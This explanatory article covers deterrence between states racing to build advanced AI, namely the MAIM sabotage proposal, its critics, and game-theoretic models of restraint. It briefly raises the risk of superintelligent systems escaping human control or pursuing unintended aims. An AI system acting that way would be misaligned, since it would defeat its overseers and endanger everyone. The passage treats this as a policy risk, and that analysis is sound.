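# Deterrence and Mutual Threats Between AI Developers: Stability, Attribution and Misperception

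## What deterrence between AI developers means

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect that the action will fail or do it more harm than good. Strategists developed most of the theory in the late 1950s and early 1960s, with nuclear weapons in mind, and some now apply it to the competition to build advanced AI. A state that fears what a rival's AI project may become could threaten to sabotage it, through anything from covert interference to open cyberattack, or to physically strike the data centres where it runs. The rival could threaten the same in return. One proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), relies on such a balance, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Strategists disagree about whether these threats would make conflict less likely or more likely.

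### Threats and what they demand

Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm an attacker in retaliation. During the Cold War, the United States warned the Soviet Union that an invasion of Western Europe could lead to nuclear attacks on Soviet territory. Deterrence by denial convinces a potential attacker that an attack would achieve nothing, as when a bank keeps offline copies of its records so that a hacker who wipes the originals gains little. Both terms date from 1960, according to *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography. In *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Mallory prefers denial where feasible, because punishment requires continuous coercion while denial gives the defender some control over the outcome.

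Both forms of deterrence have problems when applied to AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the strategist Karl Mueller observes that denial deters only if attacking takes resources or carries risk. Some attacks on AI projects would need very little investment, and an attacker who risks almost nothing may as well try even if the attack will probably fail. Punishment in kind is weak because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own AI sector if the leader's were damaged too, so the leader would have to threaten something worse.

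Compellence is a threat meant to make the target do something, such as stop what it is doing or hand over what it has. John F. Kennedy's 1962 demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba is the standard nuclear case. Both deterrence and compellence require a promise not to punish a target that complies, since a target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes the economist Thomas Schelling's classic account of deterrence as combining credible threats with such assurances.

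A threat against an AI project already under way can be either compellence or deterrence, depending on what it demands. If one government tells another to shut down a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) that began last month, that is compellence by Mallory's definitions, because the target must act and give up something of value. If it instead tells the other government to keep what it has but not begin fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, that is deterrence, because the target can comply by carrying on as before.

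Whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence therefore depends on how far the project has got, and this can change even if the wording of the threat doesn't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If so, a ban on fully automated research would start as deterrence and gradually become compellence, and the two governments might disagree about when it had. The difference matters because a government that obeys a deterrent threat can say it never meant to do the thing, while one that obeys a compellent threat has to back down in front of its rivals and its own public.

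A threat works only if it is credible, meaning that the target believes the threatener can and will carry it out. Credibility was the weak point of America's nuclear guarantee to Europe. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. Credibility also depends partly on reputation, and Mallory notes that a state that bluffs and then backs down finds the damage hard to repair. Nuclear threats work despite such doubts, according to Mueller, because even a small chance of catastrophe makes leaders careful. He adds that some attacks on an AI project must be subtle or limited enough to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but that neither side can be sure in advance where that threshold lies.

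### Striking first and striking back

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was years from having a nuclear bomb. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker strikes first because it believes its rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's air force in 1967, though historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Mueller writes that pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not.

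Writers on AI often mix the terms "preventive" and "preemptive". The original MAIM proposal refers to "preventive sabotage", while *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the proposal's critics, describes states threatening to sabotage projects "preemptively". In most of the scenarios discussed, the sabotage would be preventive, because a half-finished AI system poses no imminent threat of attack. The case is harder to classify if a government believes the finished system would disarm it within days.

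In nuclear strategy, a first strike tries to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, and a second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Missile submarines exist largely to guarantee a second strike, because an attacker cannot count on finding them all. When each side can still retaliate devastatingly after a first strike, neither gains by attacking. This balance is called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

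MAIM takes its name from MAD but works differently. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that retaliation is not central to MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that MAD depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM uses such strikes as its method of enforcement. The owner of a wrecked AI project could not use that project to retaliate and would have to turn to means outside the AI race, such as missiles, hackers or sanctions.

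The security dilemma, another idea from the nuclear period, arises when the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe and so provoke a response. If one power builds missile defences to protect its cities, the other may fear a first strike launched from behind them and build more missiles. Mueller sees the same problem in AI, because the forces a state needs to punish an attack on its data centres could also attack someone else's.

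### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes these situations compactly. Its central idea is equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. The tables below show two states, A and B. Each cell gives A's result and then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does best by racing while the other holds back.

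| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing, whether B shows restraint (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer that neither did.

The **stag hunt** is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare.

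| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint is now the best result for everyone, and it is an equilibrium. Joint racing is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects the other to race does worse by holding back alone. Each state's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to restrain. If the numbers measure amounts as well as rank, and A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, then restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

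In the game of **chicken**, two drivers head straight at each other. The game fits a confrontation in which one state insists on finishing its project and the other insists on stopping it.

| | B backs down | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs down** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Leaving aside equilibria in which the players choose at random, there are two here, and in each one side keeps going while the other swerves. Each side wants to look like the one that will not swerve, and if both succeed, they crash.

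A threat of sabotage can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a state that races alone suffers sabotage with probability *q*, and the sabotage reduces its payoff by *D*, its expected payoff from racing alone is 4 − *qD*. Once *qD* exceeds 1, this is less than the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint, so each state does better to show restraint if the other does. The threat's credibility is represented by *q*, so a threat of enormous damage can work even when its credibility is low. But joint racing remains an equilibrium, so a state with no temptation to cheat may still race because it fears the other will. The calculation also omits the losses that the state carrying out the sabotage would suffer, which are why the threat's credibility is in doubt.

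### Who the players are

Most writing on the subject is about the governments of the United States and China. Both countries have nuclear weapons, strong cyber forces and AI developers at or near the frontier.

Companies build most frontier AI, and their investment is on the scale of state budgets. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, put private AI investment in the United States at more than $100 billion in 2024, with the largest cloud companies spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. Companies could in principle attack one another as well. Mueller raises this possibility in passing, but little has been written about it.

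Third states with weak AI programmes have fewer options and possibly stronger fears. Only a few countries produce frontier models. If the important thresholds need far more computing power than anyone has yet used, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, while others would risk military irrelevance unless they secured some kind of agreement. States with weak programmes can still do harm. Russia, for instance, has no company at the AI frontier but has a large nuclear arsenal and long experience of cyber operations.

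A government has reasons to treat a private company's project as the work of the company's home state. The data centres stand on that state's territory, so a strike on them is a strike on the state. The state can also regulate the company, buy from it and, in an emergency, take over its computers. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long such a takeover would take, from the political decision to the moment the computers are running for a national purpose. A cautious rival will plan for what the home government could do with the technology, whatever the company intends.

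The assumption has limits. Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use a system built by an American company. The gap between state and company also makes reassurance harder, because a government that wanted to calm its rivals would have to counter the claims of firms that attract investors by describing their products as world-changing.

### Why attack an AI project at all

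The fears centre on superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If AI systems begin to improve their successors, progress could speed up sharply, and a small lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Mueller writes that advocates of the idea expect such a lead to bring offensive power that others cannot resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

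Pruet and colleagues use a scenario with two nations to show why it matters how quickly the benefits of AI arrive. One nation leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI capability or wait. If the benefits arrive gradually, the laggard loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If they arrive abruptly, waiting may bring a greater loss than attacking.

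The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the abrupt case would be as bad as people fear. He argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would not make a disarming first strike reliable against a state with well-prepared nuclear forces. The attacker could never test the plan in the real world, and the defender could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and other means of delivery. This argument is strong for the United States and China, but much less reassuring for a state without such forces. Leaders may also not believe it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

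The other motive is fear that a rival will lose control of a superintelligent system, which could then pursue aims its developers never intended and cannot stop. The attacker would worry more about the rival's mistakes than its ambition. Even a sincere promise not to dominate would not calm that fear, because the rival could still lose control.

### The United States and China in late 2026

American politicians talk about AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing too. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the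 US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. Mazarr similarly thinks that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Public behaviour is limited evidence about secret programmes, but if this reading is right, neither government yet sees defeat as close enough to make an attack tempting.

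Relations are still tense. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed the disputes as American chip restrictions and accusations, which China denies, that Chinese firms copy American models by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). The summit brought no major breakthrough, but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The questions still open when the leaders met included how to keep either side from mistaking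 an accident for an attack.

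## The proposal of mutual sabotage and its premises

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper also calls for staying competitive in AI and for keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands, but critics have focused on MAIM.

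### The argument

The case for MAIM consists of five claims:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence would either dominate all others or lose control of the system, and both outcomes would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. Rivals will recognize the danger while they can still act.
3. Rivals are able to disable the project.
4. They would rather disable it, and risk a war, than wait.
5. A state that knows all this will not make the attempt.

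Both outcomes in the first claim are bad for rivals, so they can judge the project a threat without knowing which one will happen. Fully automated AI research is central to the argument because it could lead to either, by widening a lead within months or by leaving humans little opportunity to check what the systems were building. Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises would not help much, since Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

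The fifth claim comes from reasoning backwards. A government deciding whether to start a bid for dominance asks what its rivals will do as the project nears completion. If it expects them to sabotage the project, it would spend billions on a system it will never use and risk a war. Its rivals reason the same way about their own projects, so no government starts one.

### The escalation ladder and the upkeep measures

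An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe measures that a state can take one at a time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes the ladder in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on AI facilities to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measure gives the targeted state a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that measure is enough, since nobody knows in advance how well any of them would work.

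Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the balance to maintain itself. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, tie sabotage to specific national security interests, keep discussing where the red lines are, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways rivals would see as drastic escalation. They also want verification, such as checks on the location of AI chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. The simplest version needs no treaty, but the more stable versions need verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja present this as a temporary arrangement for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

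Abecassis argues that the plan is circular. The original paper suggests that the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not depend on spying. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. It would have to get them by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets outside AI, which comes close to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with the espionage and sabotage states can already carry out, and develop into inspection later. This resolves the circularity, since a state can demand an inspection on suspicion alone. However, states would then be making threats based on suspicion in the early years, when the balance would be least familiar.

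In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the stability of such a balance depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The balance holds only while the total time a rival needs to notice a violation, decide what to do and do it is less than the breakout time. States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made navies scrap ships. But once AI systems that can automate AI research exist, the breakout time may be very short even for a state with little computing power, and states might have to delete those systems.

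### A description or a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim, descriptively, that MAIM is already the default situation for the AI superpowers, whether they like it or not, and, normatively, that states should preserve this situation and make it more stable. They deny that they are advocating attacks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 essay, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the MAIM paper doesn't clearly separate the two claims. One defender of MAIM conceded in the comments that the paper could have been clearer. On this defender's account, the descriptive claim is that states can already watch and cripple one another's large AI projects, and would have reason to do so if a rival pulled far ahead or seemed likely to lose control. The normative claim is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even as technology and security change.

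The descriptive claim is a weak account of the present. States may have the means and the motive for sabotage without deterring anyone, because deterrence also requires the target to expect an attack. Abecassis asks why nobody has seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. More than a year later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still described the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy. It recommends threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences against anyone who steals American models or attacks American AI infrastructure. A government that adopted this strategy would be trying to deter the attacks that MAIM relies on. The descriptive claim makes more sense as a forecast of what states will do when superintelligence seems close.

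### Would a lead bring dominance?

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Progress may stay gradual, so that nobody gets far ahead; they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States at the time. A laggard might steal the leader's model. And a nuclear-armed state could probably keep its ability to retaliate, as Fearon also argues. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney adds that even imaginative ways of disabling a nuclear arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads working.

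Defenders of MAIM reply that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. Suppose one state begins fully automated research six months before another, and the automated systems do a decade's worth of ordinary research each year. By the time the second state begins, the first is ahead by five years of ordinary research. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the main advantage would lie in inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else, so it is a mistake to ask which weapon would win a war.

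The calculation assumes that research turns quickly into power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and very unevenly across fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make things, so many of the advantages would take years to appear. The five-year lead might then give little practical advantage. Theft could shrink the lead further, although Delaney notes that China has less computing power and might not keep up even with the same models.

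These objections make dominance less likely but do not rule it out. They are weaker against the other half of the first claim, the fear that someone will lose control of a superintelligent system, because even a state with no lead could lose control of one. But a government that seriously feared this would have reason to stop its own project as well as its rival's, so the fear supports a general halt at least as well as it supports a balance of threats.

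### Would rivals see it coming and be able to stop it?

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence or experience of it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government would need to be very sure that a rival's project was about to bring dominance before it risked a war to stop it. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. He also notes that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than spying on the people building it.

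Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little persuading because their job is to watch rivals and prepare to disrupt them, even when the stakes are low. They also assume that Chinese analysts understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. This reply addresses the worry about awareness better than the worry about confidence. The two governments have since agreed to their "Super Intelligence Dialogue", so the idea has at least reached their leaders. But while an agency can prepare an attack on its own initiative, political leaders decide whether to carry out a serious one, and they would need the level of confidence that Wildeford and Delaney describe.

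The claim also depends on how fast AI takes off. Rivals may not react in time to a very fast takeoff, while a slow one may never give the leader a decisive strategic advantage for rivals to prevent. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would give China time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections fall in this range, though Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that takeoff would be too fast for rivals to respond. Rivals must also be able to observe progress, which according to AI Frontiers is harder than the original paper acknowledges.

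In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that sabotage would work on the scale required. As Mazarr later put it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects attacks to delay a project but not end it, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the crisis simulations Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

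Hendrycks and Khoja counter that the most advanced AI projects are unusually exposed. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Delaney mentions that a government that suspected someone had tampered with its AI might not trust the system with military work, even if the suspicion was wrong.

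The two sides are partly discussing different goals. Interrupting one training run might require disrupting only a few sites, while ending a rival's AI development would require dealing with every site to which the work could move. The evidence that sabotage can interrupt a project is much stronger than the evidence that it can end one. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage would keep working if states repeated it, since the target learns from each attack which weakness to repair.

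MAIM may become less workable over time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that more efficient methods and better hardware will eventually make frontier development possible without big data centres. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks could deter them. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear escalation, without the milder options that give MAIM most of its appeal.

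### Would they really attack?

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that a state might fear the consequences of sabotage more than it feared its rival's project. They interpret the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China believed that, it might not attack American AI even if it expected superintelligence to bring American domination. Governments also regard training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks so harmless.

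Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the complaint from Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is coercive. They consider the state bidding for total dominance the aggressor, and regard another state's threat to stop it as self-defense. This argument may help a government justify an attack to its own public, but it does not reduce the risk of retaliation, because the target will disagree.

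The main precedent offered for MAIM is America's action against Iran's nuclear programme. It fits poorly because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, whereas the United States and China both have them. The Cuban missile crisis is a better precedent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war then to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see a rival's AI systems improving themselves very quickly. Delaney suggests that a war over Taiwan would make attacks on American AI infrastructure seem less outlandish.

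The objection about credibility therefore still holds in peacetime, and is strongest for physical strikes. Threats of covert sabotage and cyberattacks are more credible, since states already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but these measures are also the most likely to cause only a delay.

### Would the threat make a state hold back?

Rehman and colleagues raise a problem that remains even if the attack is certain to come. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or races and suffers sabotage, so it might as well race and hope the sabotage fails.

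Some algebra makes the objection exact. Suppose winning the race is worth *W* to a state, having no project is worth nothing, and sabotage would succeed with probability *s*. Racing is then worth (1 − *s*)*W*, which is more than halting is worth unless sabotage is certain to succeed, in which case both are worth nothing. To deter the state, successful sabotage must also bring some further loss *C*, such as wasted investment or war damage, and *sC* must be greater than (1 − *s*)*W*. If sabotage works nine times in ten, *C* has to be more than a ninth of *W*. If it works half the time, *C* has to be more than *W*, which in the scenarios that worry Hendrycks and colleagues is the value of lasting dominance over the world.

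Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without a mathematical model. Wrecking a project is deterrence by denial, which is relatively stable but works only if the project is almost certain to fail. If sabotage can only delay the project, the attacker must also threaten punishment, either against assets outside AI or through general hostilities, which raises the risk of escalation. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might hold back even when failure is not almost certain, because a high chance of losing a huge investment can frighten a government even if the expected result favours going ahead. But private companies do most of the building, and a government may let them continue for fear of losing its only chance to win.

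Rehman and colleagues also point out that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could block the attack. The threat therefore gives a state determined to race a reason to go faster.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a rival that will not stop. If states reserve the most severe sabotage for the riskiest methods, above all fully automated research, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting a project against attack also diverts money and effort from research. And a rival reveals its intentions if it refuses to talk and fortifies its project while others step up the pressure.

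Most of this reply is sound, but it lowers the standard from preventing bids for dominance, as the original proposal intended, to making them slower and more expensive. Its last part is also doubtful, because a state may fortify its data centres out of fear, and a rival that takes this as proof of aggression could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly develop a better answer to Rehman and colleagues, whose objection assumes that halting leaves a state with nothing. If its rival halts too, the state keeps its place in the balance of power, which has some value *H*. Racing is then attractive only if (1 − *s*)*W* − *sC* is greater than *H*, where *s* is the chance that sabotage works, *W* is the value of victory and *C* is the extra cost of being sabotaged. If *C* is zero and sabotage works half the time, the threat deters whenever parity is worth more than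 half as much as victory. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. The threat is much more likely to work as part of such a bargain than as a demand that one side stop.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made mutual assured destruction work. They find that AI does not meet four of them and that the other three are uncertain.

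| What made MAD work | The situation with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of nuclear weapons | Progress comes in small steps, and no single step resembles a launch | Fails |
| Each side can see an attack coming | States might hide their projects, or misjudge the ones they can see | Fails |
| Each side knows who attacked | AI could help attackers imitate someone else | Fails |
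| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could break | Uncertain |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the target can rebuild or move | Uncertain |
| The weapons are hard to lose control of | Advanced AI might escape human control | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand all of this | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles | Fails |

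Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair because MAIM relies on what they call pre-emption, not retaliation. They say it works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, and does not need forces that can survive a first strike. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay also notes that parts of the list treat MAIM as a contest between AI systems that carry out attacks, when it concerns attacks on AI projects.

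This removes the condition about surviving a first strike, and also the one about attribution if the sabotage works without explanation. The risk of losing control of AI also has a different role, because under MAIM it is a reason to attack. But the proposal still needs red lines that both sides understand, some knowledge of what rivals are doing, and sabotage that works. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about these requirements apply to pre-emption as much as to retaliation.

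Giving up retaliation also has a drawback. Under MAD a state can stay safe by doing nothing, because it carries out its threat only if someone attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper that models the AI race mathematically, finds that the race has no equivalent of a credible second strike. Under MAIM a state may have to attack a rival that has attacked nobody, because of what it thinks the rival's project will become, and it has to get that judgement right under pressure, perhaps many times. For this reason some of the RAND critics want to rebuild something like a second strike. Mazarr would add promises not to attack first, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the AI sector resilient enough to withstand an attack.

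### Where the instability comes from

Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but argue that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers and that MAIM offers ways to manage them. For example, a laggard such as Russia might choose outright war if it had no other means of slowing its rivals, and milder forms of sabotage would give it an alternative.

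This reply depends on what states would do if nobody had proposed MAIM. If they would attack threatening projects anyway, agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation is an improvement. If they would not, as Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war suggest, a policy of threatening sabotage creates a new danger. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states are already inclined to attack, but so far neither government has shown much sign of this.

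Critics describe the threat both as not credible enough to deter anyone and as dangerous enough to start a war. These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be true. A threat that nobody takes seriously in calm times may do nothing to slow a race, and then become believable in a crisis, when both sides have invested too much to back down easily. That would be the worst combination, and Hendrycks and Khoja's reply does not rule it out.

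### How likely it is, and whether to want it

Delaney estimates probabilities for a simplified version of the argument, in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney puts the chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If China expects this, the chance that it responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months is about 60%. If it does respond this way, the chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war is also about 60%. Multiplying the three gives a chance of roughly 25% that all of this happens.

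These figures are one researcher's judgements, and raising each to 80% would double the total. The estimate counts a six-month delay as success, which is far less than Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for. But it also assumes the attacks happen, so it may leave out successful deterrence, in which the United States expects attacks and never races.

For Delaney, whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chances of making superintelligence safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a slowdown raises the chance of safe superintelligence from 60% to 80%, a shared future is as good as an American-led one, and both nuclear war and unsafe superintelligence have zero value. MAIM is then the better choice if it carries less than a 25%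 chance of nuclear war. If a shared future is only three-quarters as good, however, MAIM has no advantage even without any risk of war.

Barnett and Scher compare a world of mutual sabotage threats with an American government project to reach superintelligence first. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium in the first case and high in the second. They rate the risk of war as high in both, and as low only if states agree to jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI development.

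## When restraint is stable: the game-theoretic models

Rivals would have less need to threaten sabotage if fear of a catastrophe were enough to make them hold back. Since late 2024 several researchers have built game-theoretic models to find out whether it is, and their results range from stable restraint to mutual sabotage. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the models assume that one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely even when its rival keeps racing. If it doesn't, the state that holds back loses the race and still faces the same risk of catastrophe.

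### Weighing the risk against the prize

The simplest model is in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives the larger payoff, though the other still benefits from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it has a better than even chance. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries’ payoffs by a fixed amount, which represents dangers such as losing control of AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

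A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of getting the higher of the two payoffs. If the payoffs differ by 100 and accelerating raises that chance from 50% to 80%, the expected gain is 30 before the shared cost. When the shared cost is below 30, each country accelerates whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with the same even chance they would have had at the baseline pace but also bear the cost. When the shared cost is above 30, neither wants to be the only one accelerating, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. In general, restraint is stable if *K* > (0.5 − *x*)*G*, where *K* is the shared cost, *G* is the gap between the payoffs and *x* is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one.

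Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, however large the risk. A country whose rival is accelerating will face the shared risk anyway, so it does better to accelerate too and take an even chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need ways to verify each other's pace as well as agreement about the danger.

How much verification rivals would need depends on how much better restraint is than racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think it is much better. They start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, they argue, an American project would invite attack and might escape control, as in the case for MAIM. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system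 could overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their printed table matches their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even poor verification would be enough, which supports their claim that verification need not be perfect.

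But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state that holds back alone, which is only slightly worse than the 1 it gets from a mutual race. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is worth −100, the confidence required rises to about 93%. In one of their examples, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it races. To hold back, it would also need high confidence, more than 90%, that China would do the same.

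They argue that a state could race without much risk of attack only if its rivals did not grasp what superintelligence meant, could not detect the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The danger of attack is therefore part of what makes restraint attractive in their model. If a government shares Rendall and colleagues' doubts that a superpower would start such a war, racing alone will look better to it than the model assumes.

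### How a shared catastrophe can drop out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches a much bleaker result. It models the end of a race, when two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The leader, which deploys first, pays for the investment and takes most or all of the prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe. Time spent on safety research makes the system more likely to be safe, but each extra month helps less than the one before.

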